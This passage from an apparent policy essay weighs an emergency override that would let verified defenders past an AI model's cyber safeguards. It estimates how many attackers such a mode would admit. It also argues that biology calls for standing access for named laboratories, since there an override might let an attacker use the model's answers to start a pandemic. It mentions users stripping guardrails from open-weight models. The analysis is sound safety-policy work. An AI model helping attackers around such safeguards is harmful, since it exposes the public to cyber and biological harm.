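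This problem may not show up in the simple model. Suppose honest requests rise tenfold, from 950 to 9,500, but the new ones come from people with no emergency, while the number of attackers stays at 50. The checks now admit about 1,800 defenders for every attacker, but the total benefit has barely changed. The attackers do as much harm as before, and reviewers must look for them among ten times as many cases. A provider should judge the mode by how many real investigations it speeds up. When most activations involve the same kind of mistaken block, the provider should fix the classifier so that defenders don't need the emergency mode for that work.

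### Does the case extend to biology?

Fable 5's safeguards also block some high-risk biology requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, as Axios reported when the model was released. Anthropic's cyber programme leaves those safeguards in place, so a company approved for malware analysis gets no extra help with pathogens. Legitimate biologists also encounter false positives, such as the disease modeller whose sessions switched models at "Hello", though an emergency override would be an odd way to fix that fault.

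The benefits of an override look smaller in biology. Even when an outbreak is urgent, a public health laboratory spends much of its time collecting samples and running tests, so a day's wait for a model's answer would less often decide the outcome. The people who do this work are also easier to identify, because a country has few laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, compared with the many thousands of companies that might suffer a breach. A provider could verify nearly all of these laboratories before any outbreak.

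A biological attack could do far more harm than a cyberattack. Companies can patch software and restore it from backups, but a vaccine takes months at best. Suppose one admitted attacker in 100,000 used the model's answers to start a pandemic that cost $10 trillion. The average harm would be $100 million per admitted attacker. At the starting break-even ratio of about 180, the benefits of the narrow cyber mode would cover only about $1.8 million per admitted attacker. The one-in-100,000 chance is also an invented number, but it would have to be much lower for the benefits to outweigh the harm.

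Open-weight models may limit what an attacker would gain here as well. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the models' guardrails for biology as well as cyber. But the estimate that these models trail the frontier by a few months comes from cyber tests, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from those tests about other abilities. An open-weight model that is close to the frontier at finding software flaws could be much further behind, or no further behind, at helping someone grow a virus.

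Standing access for named laboratories therefore suits biology better than an override granted to anyone who states a need. Anthropic expects the same problem to arise in other fields as models improve, since many abilities help both attackers and defenders. A provider considering an emergency mode in one of those fields would need to know how much harm an hour's delay would cause, whether it can identify the defenders in advance, and whether anyone can repair the damage if it admits an attacker.
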